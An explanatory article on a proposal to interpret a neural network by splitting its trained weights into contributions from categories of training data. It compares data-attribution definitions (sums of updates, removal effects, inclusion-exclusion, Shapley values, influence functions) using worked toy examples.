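# Explaining a neural network by splitting its weights among the branches of its training data

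## The proposal and the background it needs

Splitting a neural network's weights by data source is a proposed way of explaining what the network has learned. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers by running the program on many examples. Under the proposal, an analyst would sort the examples into categories and write the trained weights as a sum of one contribution from each category, plus corrections for how the categories affected one another. The analyst would then use those contributions to explain the network's behaviour. The idea comes from a few sentences of one comment in a 2024 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, and the commenter gave no procedure for carrying it out.

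The proposal belongs to interpretability, which *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, a reference page on the same forum, LessWrong, defines as people's ability to understand how machine learning systems work and make decisions. The field exists because training doesn't document how the resulting network works. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes large language models, the networks that power chatbots, as "grown, not built". Researchers run training data through a network until they get a working system, but nobody really knows how it works. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but nothing indicates what each weight does.

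### How training sets the weights

The weights of a network, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, usually written θ. In a large language model, this vector has billions of entries. The model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and combines the results through many layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word.

The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For a single prediction, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually followed. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The training loss is the average over many predictions.

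The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope. Take a network with three weights, a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0) and a step size of 0.1: the first weight falls by 0.02, the second rises by 0.05 and the third stays where it is. The training program then computes a new gradient at the new weights, usually on a fresh batch of examples, and repeats this a great many times. (Large models mostly use refinements that also keep running averages of past gradients, but the principle is the same.)

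The training distribution is the mix of examples used in training, including the kinds of text and their proportions. A category's share is the fraction of examples that belong to it. Because the loss is an average over examples, the gradient is too. If a tenth of the text is botany and the rest is zoology, the gradient at any given weights is 0.1 times the botany gradient plus 0.9 times the zoology gradient. A single step of plain gradient descent therefore splits exactly by source, which is probably the best reason to expect that the finished weights might split as well. Over many steps, the contributions become harder to separate, because later botany gradients depend on how zoology text has already changed the weights.

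Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on a smaller, chosen dataset, starting from the weights that the first round of training produced. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or into a model specialized in law or programming.

### What the comment proposed

The comment appeared under a post against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from its internal parts. The post's author believed that the way to understand a thing is generally through the larger forms that produced it. For example, the conflict between farmers and bandits explains a king better than the arrangement of his molecules does. The author argued that the world likewise leaves imprints on a network through gradient descent, that these imprints are spread out, and that it makes more sense in principle to study how outside influences such as the dataset shaped the network.

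Another participant asked what a useful non-mechanistic model would look like. The author gave a company's accounts as an example. Revenue from each product adds up to revenue for each product category and then to total revenue, which splits into profit and various kinds of expense. The accounts don't show how anyone makes or sells the products, but a manager can use them to find the failing product line.

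Similarly, the proposal would interpret a neural network by mapping how different branches of the world affected it. The simplest version would divide the world into categories such as plants, animals and fungi, and write the weight vector as a sum of each category's contribution, presumably with interaction terms.

The author immediately acknowledged two obstacles. Training data probably leans heavily towards the animal branch, and within it towards humans. People also use language models in a fairly narrow range of situations that do not match the division into plants, animals and fungi. The author concluded that, realistically, one would need a "more pragmatic model", but did not say what that would be. With skewed data, the split might consist of one enormous human part and several very small ones, which would explain little. The mismatch with use is a problem even if the split is perfectly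 accurate, because knowing how much of the network is due to fungi does not help someone understand why a chatbot got a spreadsheet formula wrong.

The proposal also can't be computed as worded. The comment refers to branches of the world, but a network is trained on text about mushrooms, which people wrote in English, for a purpose, in the style of a field guide or a recipe. Whatever those texts carry besides fungi would end up in the fungi part. The author had seen this difficulty in a related idea. In the original post, the author considered clustering data points by their gradients, so that examples that push the weights in similar directions would fall into one group, but raised two problems. Data points are only fragments of the larger picture, so the clusters would not follow the structure of the world faithfully. Each gradient is also as long as the weight vector, so the calculation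 would need enormous computing resources. At two bytes per number, the gradient for one example in a network of a billion weights takes up two gigabytes, and a million examples would need two petabytes. Another participant replied that Eric Michaud had already clustered examples by gradient and used the clusters to break a language model's behaviour into separate skills.

For any calculation, a branch has to be a category of training data, such as text about plants. A branch can contain smaller branches. For example, text about living things includes text about fungi, which includes text about yeast.

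Explaining a network by its features and circuits is different from explaining it by the sources of its training data. A feature is a recognisable pattern in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes on a given input. A circuit is a set of connected pieces that together carry out some step of the computation. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, researchers found a feature for gender, and removing it changed the probabilities that the network gave to pronouns. This shows something about how the network produces pronouns, but not which training texts gave rise to the feature. The post's author asked whether removing the feature would also stop the network from discussing anisogamy, the difference in size between eggs and sperm. The researcher who had brought up the example did not expect so small a model to have a single gender feature that covered both. A method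 can also split a network's weights without splitting them by source. Filan (2025), in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, interviewed the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey about attribution-based parameter decomposition, which also writes the weights as a sum of vectors. Each vector in that method is meant to be a mechanism, a piece of machinery that the network needs on some inputs and not on others. These mechanisms need not correspond to branches of the data, because every branch might have contributed to the same mechanism, and a single branch might have contributed to hundreds.

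Doubts about the inside-out approach spread beyond the forum. In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for finding features. Two months later AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) attributed the field's lack of results to a flawed founding assumption. But in April Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for more such work and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Disappointment with features is at most a reason to look for alternatives, and is not evidence that this proposal works.

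### The target equation

With three branches, the proposal comes to this:

weights after training = starting weights
+ part(plants) + part(animals) + part(fungi)
+ term(plants, animals) + term(plants, fungi) + term(animals, fungi)
+ term(plants, animals, fungi)

Every term on the right is a vector with as many entries as the weight vector. The starting weights are usually random. For a fine-tuning run, they are the weights from the earlier training, and the parts account only for what fine-tuning changed.

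A part is what the equation assigns to one branch. An interaction term is what a set of branches contributes jointly, beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. Interaction terms can arise even when no text mixes two subjects. Suppose that every document is purely about plants or purely about animals. Both kinds use Latin species names, so either kind alone could teach the network how such names work. Suppose also that a weight starts at zero and reaches 1.0 after training on plants alone, 1.0 after training on animals alone, and 1.2 after training on both. The two separate contributions add up to 2.0, so the interaction term is −0.8, which reflects the redundancy between the branches. Branches can also teach something together that neither teaches alone. A network trained only on text about plants or only on text about fungi does not need to learn how the two differ, but a network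 trained on both does.

One way to make this exact is to imagine a separate training run for every combination of branches. Write θ(plants) for the weights after training on plants alone, θ(plants, animals) for the weights after training on both, and θ₀ for the starting weights. Then

part(plants) = θ(plants) − θ₀

term(plants, animals) = θ(plants, animals) − θ(plants) − θ(animals) + θ₀

and the higher terms follow the same pattern, each one subtracting everything that smaller combinations have already explained. With these definitions the target equation is always exactly true, for any network and any choice of branches, because the last term absorbs whatever the earlier ones missed. So the equation by itself is no discovery about networks. What matters is how quickly the terms shrink.

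The number of terms grows quickly with the number of branches. Three branches give seven vectors besides the starting weights, while twenty give 1,048,575, including 20 single-branch parts, 190 pairwise terms and 1,140 terms for sets of three. A person could use the split as a summary if the single parts and perhaps a few pairs account for nearly all of the change in the weights. But if the terms for large sets of branches are as big as the rest, the split only restates the original network in a much longer form.

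### What a successful split would allow

The most direct use is predicting what would happen without some of the data. A publisher might withdraw its books, or a developer might wonder whether a model would be safer had it never seen certain chemistry papers. Under the definitions above, the weights without fungi are the full weights minus every item that involves fungi:

θ(plants, animals) = θ(all) − part(fungi) − term(plants, fungi) − term(animals, fungi) − term(plants, animals, fungi)

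If the interactions are small, subtracting the fungi part alone approximates a network trained without the fungi text. This prediction can be tested, at least for a network small enough to train twice, by retraining it without that text and comparing the two results.

A split could also trace a behaviour to its source. Suppose that a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a certain mushroom is safe to eat. An analyst could measure how much more likely the network is to answer "safe" than "poisonous", remove one part at a time, and see which removal changes this difference most. If removing the cookery part changed it more than removing the mycology part, the developer would know to inspect the cookery texts. The developer could also edit the network by subtracting some or all of a part, or adding more of it, and keep the altered network without retraining.

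Both of these uses need more than an accurate sum of weights, because even an exact split of the weights can leave a behaviour unassigned. Layers feed into one another, so a network's output depends on products of weights. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by one weight and then by a second. Both weights start at zero, the plants part is (1, 0), the animals part is (0, 1), and there is no interaction term. The full network has weights (1, 1) and passes its input through unchanged, but removing either part makes the output zero. The two branches are completely separate in the weights, but the behaviour needs both, so there is no sensible way to say how much of it is due to plants.

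The equation also does not determine the individual vectors. Any set with the right total satisfies it, including one that assigns the whole network to fungi and nothing to anything else. Separate training runs are one way to choose among these sets, but they take a lot of compute. They also describe networks other than the one being explained, and an analyst might prefer to know what the fungi text did during the original run. The two approaches can give different answers even for a network with a single weight.

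## What "due to a branch" can mean: a one-weight example

The comment under *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* refers to what is "due to" plants, animals and fungi, but does not define "due to". Several definitions are reasonable, and a reader can compare them by hand on a network with a single weight.

The loss on a text from a given branch is ½(w − a)², where w is the weight and a is the branch's preferred weight, the value of w at which that loss is zero. Animal text has a share of 0.90 and a preferred weight of 1, plant text has a share of 0.08 and a preferred weight of 3, and fungus text has a share of 0.02 and a preferred weight of −2.

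Training on one branch alone takes w to that branch's preferred weight. Training on everything minimises the share-weighted average of the three losses. The slope of that average is

0.90(w − 1) + 0.08(w − 3) + 0.02(w + 2) = w − 1.10

so gradient descent settles at 1.10, which is the share-weighted average of 1, 3 and −2. Suppose that training starts from w = 0. How much of the 1.10 is due to fungi?

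### Adding up the updates

An analyst could record each change that fungus text makes to the weight during training and add the changes up to get the branch's sum of updates. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (Sundararajan and Krichene, 2022) uses nearly the same words as the comment. It describes the gradient step on an example as the movement in the weights "due to" that example, and says this holds by the definition of gradient descent.

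They were building on TracIn, a method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020). TracIn credits each training example with the fall in the loss on a test example at the steps that used that training example. If every step uses a single training example, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in loss over the run. Real training uses batches, and Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide a change in loss among the examples in a batch, so they used an approximation that holds for small steps. Changes in the weights don't have this problem, since a plain gradient step splits exactly by source.

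To get a formula, suppose that the steps are so small that w moves smoothly, and let t be the total of the step sizes so far. Then

dw/dt = −(w − 1.10), which gives w(t) = 1.10(1 − e^(−t))

At time t, a branch with share p and preferred weight a pushes the weight at the rate p(a − w(t)). Adding up this push from the start until time T gives the branch's part:

part = p(a − 1.10)T + 1.10p(1 − e^(−T))

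At T = 10 the weight is within 0.0001 of 1.10, and its parts are 0.09 for animals, 1.61 for plants and −0.60 for fungi. At T = 20 the parts are −0.81, 3.13 and −1.22. Both sets add up to 1.10, so the split is exact. But the weight hardly moved between those two times, while the plants part nearly doubled and the animals part changed sign. The split therefore depends on how long training continued after the weight had converged.

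The drift comes from the term with T in it. At w = 1.10, plant text pushes the weight up by 0.152 per unit of time, animal text pushes it down by 0.090, and fungus text pushes it down by 0.062. These pushes cancel, so the weight stays put, but the three parts keep changing. The animals part peaks at about 0.68 when w passes 1, at t ≈ 2.4. After that, animal text pushes the weight down, so the part shrinks, reaching zero at T = 11.

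Something similar probably happens in large language models. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so individual texts still have gradients at the end of training, even if the average gradient is close to zero. Developers usually reduce the step size late in training, which makes the tallies change more slowly, but the split then depends on the schedule they chose. The pushes would all shrink to zero, and the parts would stop changing, only in a network that fits every training example perfectly.

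Some evidence suggests that credit shifts between sources during a real run. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tracked how much different texts lowered the loss of GPT-2, a small language model, as it trained. Early on, general text contributed a lot whatever the test topic was, which they attributed to the model learning grammar and common knowledge from it. Later, the contribution of general text faded and text close to the test topic dominated. They measured credit for lowering the loss, not for moving the weights, but both depend on where in the run the analyst stops counting.

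The order of the texts also matters. Suppose training goes through the branches one at a time, converging on each before starting the next. With animals first, then plants, then fungi, the weight goes from 0 to 1 to 3 to −2, so the parts are 1, 2 and −5. In the opposite order, the parts are −2 for fungi, 5 for plants and −2 for animals. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes research that accepts this dependence on order and treats each use of an example as a separate event, because the same example can have different effects at different points in training.

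A sum of updates also counts much that has disappeared by the end of the run. An alternative is to leave an example out of a single step, run the remaining steps as before, and see what changes at the end. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) traces this method to Hara and colleagues. In the one-weight network, any change to the weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−t) over a further time t. If fungus text pushes the weight down by 0.05 around t = 2, that push shrinks to less than 0.00002 by T = 10, but the sum of updates still includes the whole 0.05.

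### Retraining without a branch

A developer deciding whether to drop the fungus text needs the removal effect rather than the history of the run. The removal effect is the weight after retraining without a branch, minus the weight after training on everything. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls TracIn's perspective "orthogonal" to the removal perspective, because the earlier methods the survey covers all defined influence through changes to the training set.

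Without animals, the remaining data is 80% plants and 20% fungi, so the weight settles at 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.00. Without plants it settles at 0.935, and without fungi at 1.163. Subtracting the original weight of 1.10 from each gives removal effects of +0.90, −0.165 and +0.063. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the same order when defining the change in the weights from removing one example. Many other works subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number means that a source's presence raises the quantity.

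These three effects add up to 0.80. With the signs flipped they add up to −0.80, which isn't 1.10 either. There is no reason why they should add up to 1.10, since each one compares the trained network with a different trained network, and none compares it with the untrained one. So removal effects are not parts in the sense of the target equation, although they are exactly right for predicting what happens when a developer deletes one branch. (Influence functions estimate them without retraining.)

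Predicting the effect of deleting two branches is harder. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library of attribution tools whose methods assume that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the one-weight network, this works very well for plants and fungi. Their removal effects add up to −0.102, and removing both lowers the weight by 0.10, to 1. The effects for animals and plants add up to +0.735, but removing both leaves only fungus text and lowers the weight by 3.10, to −2, so the prediction has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. The assumption is fairly safe here as long as most of the data stays.

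Garima and colleagues object to removal for another reason. If the data contains two copies of a text, deleting one will probably change nothing, even if the two together had a large influence. This is a good objection to using removal to assign credit, but not to using it to predict what deletion will do, because a developer who deletes one copy really will get much the same network. Random variation between training runs is a problem for both uses. Sundararajan and Krichene point out that dropping one person's data from a large dataset may barely change the model, so this variation can hide the effect, and their experiments confirmed this. If two runs on identical data gave weights that differed by 0.1, an analyst could not detect the fungi effect of 0.063 from one pair of runs.

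### Training on every combination

Three branches give eight possible training sets, including the empty one. The weight is 0 with no data, 1 with only animals, 3 with only plants and −2 with only fungi. It is 1.163 with animals and plants, 0.935 with animals and fungi, and 2.00 with plants and fungi. With all three branches it is 1.10.

The parts and interaction terms of the target equation follow a general rule called inclusion–exclusion. If v(B) is the weight after training on the set of branches B, the term for a set A is

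term(A) = sum over all subsets B of A of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B)

where |A| is the number of branches in A. The single parts are 1, 3 and −2. The term for animals and plants is 1.163 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −2.84. For animals and fungi it is +1.93, for plants and fungi +1.00, and for all three −1.00. Apart from rounding, the seven numbers add up to 1.10.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this expansion exists and is unique for any number that depends on which datasets went into training. Countless sets of vectors satisfy the target equation because it only has to match the network trained on all the datasets. Inclusion–exclusion has to match all eight results with the same eight numbers (the starting weight and the seven terms), and only one set of numbers does.

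Subtracting every term that involves fungi gives 1.10 − (−2 + 1.93 + 1.00 − 1.00), which is 1.163 before rounding, the correct value. Subtracting only the fungi part gives 3.10, which is useless. The interaction terms are as large as the parts, even though the network only averages three numbers. Averaging alone makes the branches interact, because adding a branch reduces the share of all the others.

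The single parts also don't reflect each branch's share of the data. Fungus text is a fiftieth of the data, yet its part is −2, because the run that defines that part uses only fungus text.

The parts also depend on the starting weight. If the untrained network had w = 1 instead of 0, the parts would be 0, 2 and −3, and animal text would get no credit for the weight even though it still holds it close to 1. *Integrated Influence* (2025) argues that data attribution always involves comparison with a baseline, and proposes using a dataset that carries no information. A real network's starting weights are usually random, so the baseline for any one weight depends partly on chance. In the one-weight network, removal effects don't depend on the starting weight, because retraining reaches the same value from any start.

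### Averaging over orders

Anyone who wants one number per branch can use the Shapley value, which leaves no separate interaction terms. It is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a profit among people who earned it together. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training data and allowed a source of data to be one example or a set of examples, so a source can be a branch.

The calculation adds the branches one at a time and retrains after each addition. A branch's marginal contribution is the change in the weight when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders. Fungus text changes the weight by −2 if it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders. It changes the weight by −1.00 if only plants came before it and by −0.065 if only animals did. In the two orders where it comes last, the change is −0.063. The average over the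 six orders is −0.87. The same procedure gives 0.22 for animals and 1.75 for plants, and the three values add up to 1.10. Taking the inclusion–exclusion terms and dividing each interaction term equally among the branches involved gives the same values.

Heidari and colleagues draw a curve for each source that shows its average marginal contribution when every other source is present with probability q. The curve's height at q = 1 is the removal effect with its sign flipped, and its average height from q = 0 to q = 1 is the Shapley value. For animals, the curve falls from +1 to −0.90, because animal text raises the weight when it is the only data and lowers it when all the other branches are present. The Shapley value of 0.22 averages over the whole curve, so it doesn't show this change of sign.

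The Shapley value is usually defended as the only rule that meets four conditions, which Deng and colleagues list. A source that never makes a difference gets zero, and two sources with identical effects get equal values. If the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of two others, each source's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two. The fourth condition is that the values add up to the whole. Deng and colleagues also report a view that this last condition is unnecessary in machine learning, since a ranking of the sources is enough for many purposes. But a proposal to write the weights as a sum needs it. It is less obvious that fairness matters here, since a weight is not a payment to be shared out.

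The uniqueness of the Shapley formula doesn't settle which attribution framework to use, although Wang and colleagues say it does, because an analyst still has to decide what adding a branch means. Their own method involves such a decision. They wanted to explain one particular model, whereas retraining only measures an average over all the models that a training procedure might have produced. So they kept to the actual run and considered how the loss would have changed at each step if the step had used only some of its batch. To a first approximation (generally within 10% for a single step of GPT-2), the resulting Shapley values are the TracIn scores. The same calculation for the weights needs no approximation, because the movement in one step is exactly the sum of the branches' pushes. Each branch's Shapley value is therefore its own push, and its total over the run is the sum of updates.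 So the Shapley formula gives 0.22, 1.75 and −0.87 if adding a branch means retraining with it, and 0.09, 1.61 and −0.60 if it means including the branch in the steps of a run that stops at T = 10.

### The answers side by side

| Definition | Animals | Plants | Fungi | Interaction terms | Total | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of updates, T = 10 | 0.09 | 1.61 | −0.60 | none | 1.10 | How far did the branch push the weight during this run? |
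| Sum of updates, T = 20 | −0.81 | 3.13 | −1.22 | none | 1.10 | The same, for a run twice as long |
| Removal effect | +0.90 | −0.165 | +0.063 | none | 0.80 | How would the weight change if the developer retrained without the branch? |
| Inclusion–exclusion | 1 | 3 | −2 | animals–plants −2.84, animals–fungi +1.93, plants–fungi +1.00, all three −1.00 | 1.10 | What does the branch do alone, and what does each combination add? |
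| Shapley value | 0.22 | 1.75 | −0.87 | divided among the branches | 1.10 | What does the branch add on average, over all orders of adding the branches? |

Even the ranking of the branches differs between rows. Plants rank first in every row except removal, where animals have by far the largest effect.

In *Data Attribution*, Cherian presents a division of the field by purpose, which helps in choosing between the rows. Corroborative attribution finds support for an output, as a citation does. Game-theoretic attribution, such as the Shapley value, looks for a way of dividing credit that has certain properties. Predictive attribution forecasts what a model would do if it had trained on different data. Someone who wants to know how a publisher's withdrawal would affect a model needs a prediction, so the removal effect is the right row, and it doesn't matter that the column totals are wrong.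 The proposal is harder to place, because an analyst who wants to explain a network presumably wants parts that both add up and predict, and for this network no row of single parts does both.

### When every branch has its own weight

Suppose instead that the network has three weights, all starting at zero, and that the loss on each branch's texts depends on only one of them. Training to convergence takes the weights to (1, 3, −2). The sums of updates are (1, 0, 0) for animals, (0, 3, 0) for plants and (0, 0, −2) for fungi. These sums no longer drift, because each branch's updates shrink to zero as its weight reaches the value that minimizes that branch's loss. Retraining without animals leaves the first weight at zero and the others unchanged, so the removal effect is (−1, 0, 0), the negative of the animals part. Every interaction term is zero, and the Shapley values equal the single parts.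 In the terms of Heidari and colleagues, the curve for each branch is flat, so an analyst gets the same reading anywhere on it.

Fungus text supplies only a fiftieth of each step, so its weight has reached only −0.66 at T = 20. If the developer removed the animal text and trained for the same length of time, fungus text would supply a fifth of each step and its weight would reach −1.96. The two branches therefore interact even though they share no weights. This interaction disappears if training runs long enough to converge, or if the developer shortens the second run so that each remaining branch gets as much training as before.

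The definitions diverge even when the branches agree. If all three branches prefer 1.10 for the single weight, the sums of updates are 0.99, 0.088 and 0.022, in proportion to the shares, and they stay there however long training runs. All three removal effects are zero, because the remaining branches still bring the weight to 1.10. The single parts are 1.10 each, with interaction terms of −1.10 for every pair and +1.10 for all three. The Shapley values are 0.37 each. Fungus text is therefore responsible for 2% of the weight, none of it, all of it or a third of it, depending on the definition. "Due to" is ambiguous because the branches use the same weight and each definition divides what they share differently.

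## Computing the parts from gradients

The sum of updates is the easiest of these quantities to compute for a real network, because the training program already computes every weight change in the sum. An analyst only has to label each training example with its branch and keep a running total of the weight changes for each branch.

Let α be the step size at a given step. Let G(b) be branch b's contribution to the gradient at that step: the sum of the gradients of its examples in the batch, divided by the number of examples in the whole batch. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by

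−α × (sum of G(b) over all branches b)

and adding up the steps gives

weights after training = starting weights + sum of part(b) over all branches b

part(b) = −(sum of α × G(b) over all steps)

This tally is exact for any network, any choice of branches and any number of steps. It has no separate interaction terms because the parts already include the interactions. The program computes each gradient at weights that all the branches have already moved. In the one-weight network, fungus text pushes the weight down at a rate of 0.040 at the start of training and 0.062 once the weight has reached 1.10. The push grows only because the other branches raised the weight, but the whole increase is counted in the fungi part.

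### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

Large models mostly train with other update rules, which complicate the split to different degrees.

The split stays exact when training uses momentum. With momentum, the program moves the weights along a running total of gradients, in which each gradient counts for less at every later step. With a factor of 0.9, a gradient counts fully at its own step, 90% at the next and 81% at the one after. The program can keep a separate running total for each branch, because these add up to the full running total. A branch's gradients continue to move the weights for a while after its last example.

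Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, to discourage large weights. No training example causes this shrinkage, so Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, give it a term of its own that belongs to no example. The alternative is to pass it on. The weights are the sum of the starting weights and the parts, so shrinking the weights by some fraction shrinks each part by the same fraction:

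new part(b) = (1 − αλ) × old part(b) − α × G(b)

where λ is the strength of the decay. With a step size of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a contribution shrinks to 5% of its original size over 100,000 steps. Early training therefore counts for much less than in the plain tally.

Passing on the decay also stops the drift that made the parts depend on the length of training. In the one-weight network with λ = 0.1, the weight settles at 1.0 instead of 1.10, and the parts settle at 0 for animals, 1.6 for plants and −0.6 for fungi. Each part ends up equal to −G(b)/λ, so an analyst could calculate the split from the final weights without a record of the run. But the split depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.01, the weight settles at 1.09, hardly a change, while the parts become −8.0, 15.3 and −6.2.

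Adam, the most common update rule for language models, is harder to split by branch. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of the squared total gradient, which measures how large that weight's recent gradients have been. The square of a sum is not the sum of the squares, so this denominator does not split by branch. The theorem in *ExPLAIND* covers AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay, and treats the denominator as given. All branches share it, so their parts still add up exactly, but the size of one branch's part depends on the gradients of the others.

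On the first step, Adam's denominator is essentially the absolute value of the total gradient, so each weight moves by the learning rate α whatever the gradient's size. If botany text contributes 0.3 to a weight's gradient and zoology text contributes 0.1, botany's part is three quarters of the step, although botany alone would have moved the weight by the full α. If the contributions are 0.30 and −0.29, the total is only 0.01, and the two parts are 30α and −29α. Later denominators average over many batches, which should make such extreme cases rarer. Gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, also makes each branch's part depend on the other branches' gradients.

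The storage is manageable. For each branch, the program stores a total as long as the weight vector, plus a second vector of the same length for the branch's running gradient if it uses momentum or Adam. For a network of a billion weights at four bytes per number, the two vectors take 8 gigabytes per branch, or 160 gigabytes for twenty branches. If the branches form a tree, the program needs to store these only for the smallest branches, because a larger branch's part is the sum of the parts inside it. The analyst must choose the smallest branches before training starts, because the program can't split a total afterwards.

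Storing the changes from each training text separately takes far more space than storing one total per branch. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a 2023 forum post, describes an experiment that recorded how each training text changed the weights of a three-layer language model with 12.2 million weights. The record took up about 882 gigabytes, even without the layers that convert words to numbers and back. A single branch total for the whole network would take about 49 megabytes.

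That experiment does give some evidence that weight changes carry readable information about their sources. The researchers picked out the largest changes at each step and checked which words were unusually common in the texts behind them. For one neuron (a single unit of the network) in the last layer, many of those texts contained "war". When the researchers switched this neuron off, the prediction changed in 56% of the cases where the network predicted "war" either with or without it. This connection had not been visible in the neuron's activations. But the method did badly in the early layers. Switching off one early neuron affected predictions of 330 words, and the method had flagged only eight of them.

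### From weight changes to behaviour

An exact split of the weights still leaves the question of what each part does to the network's output. Eichin and colleagues answer it by following the output along the training run. At each step, they imagine the weights sliding in a straight line from their old values to their new ones. The output on a given input changes along the way, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus,

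change in output = (average slope of the output along the line) · (change in the weights)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The change in the weights is a sum over training examples plus a decay term, so the change in the output is too. Adding up all the steps writes the final output as the starting output plus one contribution per example, plus the effect of decay. Eichin and colleagues also prove that an analyst can add examples together in groups before doing the calculation, which is exactly what a split by branches needs. The same method works for a loss or an activation instead of an output.

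In the toy network with two weights in a row, plants set one weight to 1 and animals set the other. If both weights rise together in a single step, each branch gets half the credit for the output. If the plants weight rises first, it has no effect because the animals weight is still zero, and the animals branch gets all the credit when its weight rises later. The method therefore gives a definite answer where the final weights alone do not, but the answer depends on the order in which the weights rise.

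TracIn is an older and rougher version of the same idea. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the TracIn score as the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient, multiplied by the step size and summed over saved checkpoints. Because TracIn uses gradients at a few checkpoints instead of the average gradient along every step, its scores may not add up to the actual change in behaviour.

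In *ExPLAIND*, the parts add up to the network's output if the calculation samples enough points along each line. With 10 points per step, the reconstructed outputs gave the same answers as a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) only 74.8% of the time. With 100 points, they matched every time, as they did for two image classifiers.

The researchers also tested whether the scores pick out weights that matter. They kept only the highest-scoring weights of a digit classifier and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, the network was about as accurate as one cut down by an established method that retrains after each cut, and its outputs stayed closer to those of the original network.

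One of their case studies suggests that weight decay can be too important to leave as a separate term. They trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113. By about step 800 it had memorised the training sums but failed on new ones. It then gradually learned to generalise, and got every test sum right by step 1,939. In the last phase of training, decay influenced the outputs more than the data did. The decay setting was 4.0, forty times what they used for the digit classifier, so decay may matter less in ordinary training. Still, for a network like this one, a split that keeps decay separate would leave much of the late change in behaviour unassigned to any branch.

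Their largest model was EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model with 1.7 billion weights. They had 37 checkpoints from its training but not the full record, so they sampled a new batch of text in 35 languages and simulated one update at each checkpoint. The average change in loss was −0.000605, and the scores reproduced it with an average error of less than 0.01%. By these scores, layers that process each word position separately drove most of the early learning, while attention layers, which move information between positions, became more important after about step 60,000. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works at that size. But the researchers combined all the training text before scoring, so they did not find out what any one language contributed. They also explained only the 37 simulated updates, not the model's original training run on trillions of words.

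The method is much weaker at predicting what would happen without some of the data. The researchers tested this by training networks on random subsets of the data and comparing their outputs with predictions from the scores. For a network that distinguished cats from dogs, the rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 means they are no better than chance. TracIn and another standard method, TRAK, each scored 0.05. Eichin and colleagues note that their scores describe one training run, whereas the test measures what happens in an average one. That is a fair defence, but it means that an analyst cannot use even an exact account of the run to decide which data to delete.

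### Influence functions

Influence functions are meant for that decision. They estimate a removal effect from the finished weights and don't need a record of training.

Let N be the number of training examples, g_i the gradient of the loss on example i at the trained weights, and H the curvature of the average loss. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on every example in a group S, so that training minimises

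average loss + ε × (sum of the losses on the examples in S)

Setting ε = 0 gives the original training problem, and ε = −1/N removes the group, since each example counts for 1/N in the average. At the minimum the total gradient is zero. If ε moves slightly away from zero, the weights must shift by some δ to keep it there. The shift changes the gradient of the average loss by Hδ, and the extra weight adds ε times the group's summed gradients. Therefore

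Hδ + ε × (sum of g_i over S) = 0

Solving for δ and putting in ε = −1/N gives the estimated removal effect:

δ = (1/N) × H⁻¹ × (sum of g_i over S)

The result is a vector with one entry per weight, so each branch gets a part of the weights rather than only a score. Estimates for separate branches add up to the estimate for removing them together. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that this additivity comes from the approximation and need not hold for retraining. The formula extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in ε to full removal.

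In the one-weight network the curvature is 1, and the estimates are +0.09 for animals, −0.152 for plants and +0.062 for fungi. The true removal effects are +0.90, −0.165 and +0.063. The estimates are close for the two small branches but ten times too small for animals, because the error grows with a branch's share. The estimates also add up to zero because the gradients cancel at the optimum. So influence estimates, like the removal effects, cannot be the parts of the target equation.

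Gradient-based estimates can also miss the influence of a branch that the network fits exactly. In the network where each branch has its own weight, training takes the animals weight to 1, where the loss on animal text and its gradient are both zero. The estimated influence of animal text is then zero, although retraining without it would leave that weight at 0. The estimate is correct for a slight reduction in the share of animal text, because no other text affects that weight and training still takes it to 1. Only removing all the animal text changes the result, and the estimate misses this because it is based on the effect of a slight reduction. In a language model, the estimates are presumably worst for memorised passages, since their gradients are close to zero.

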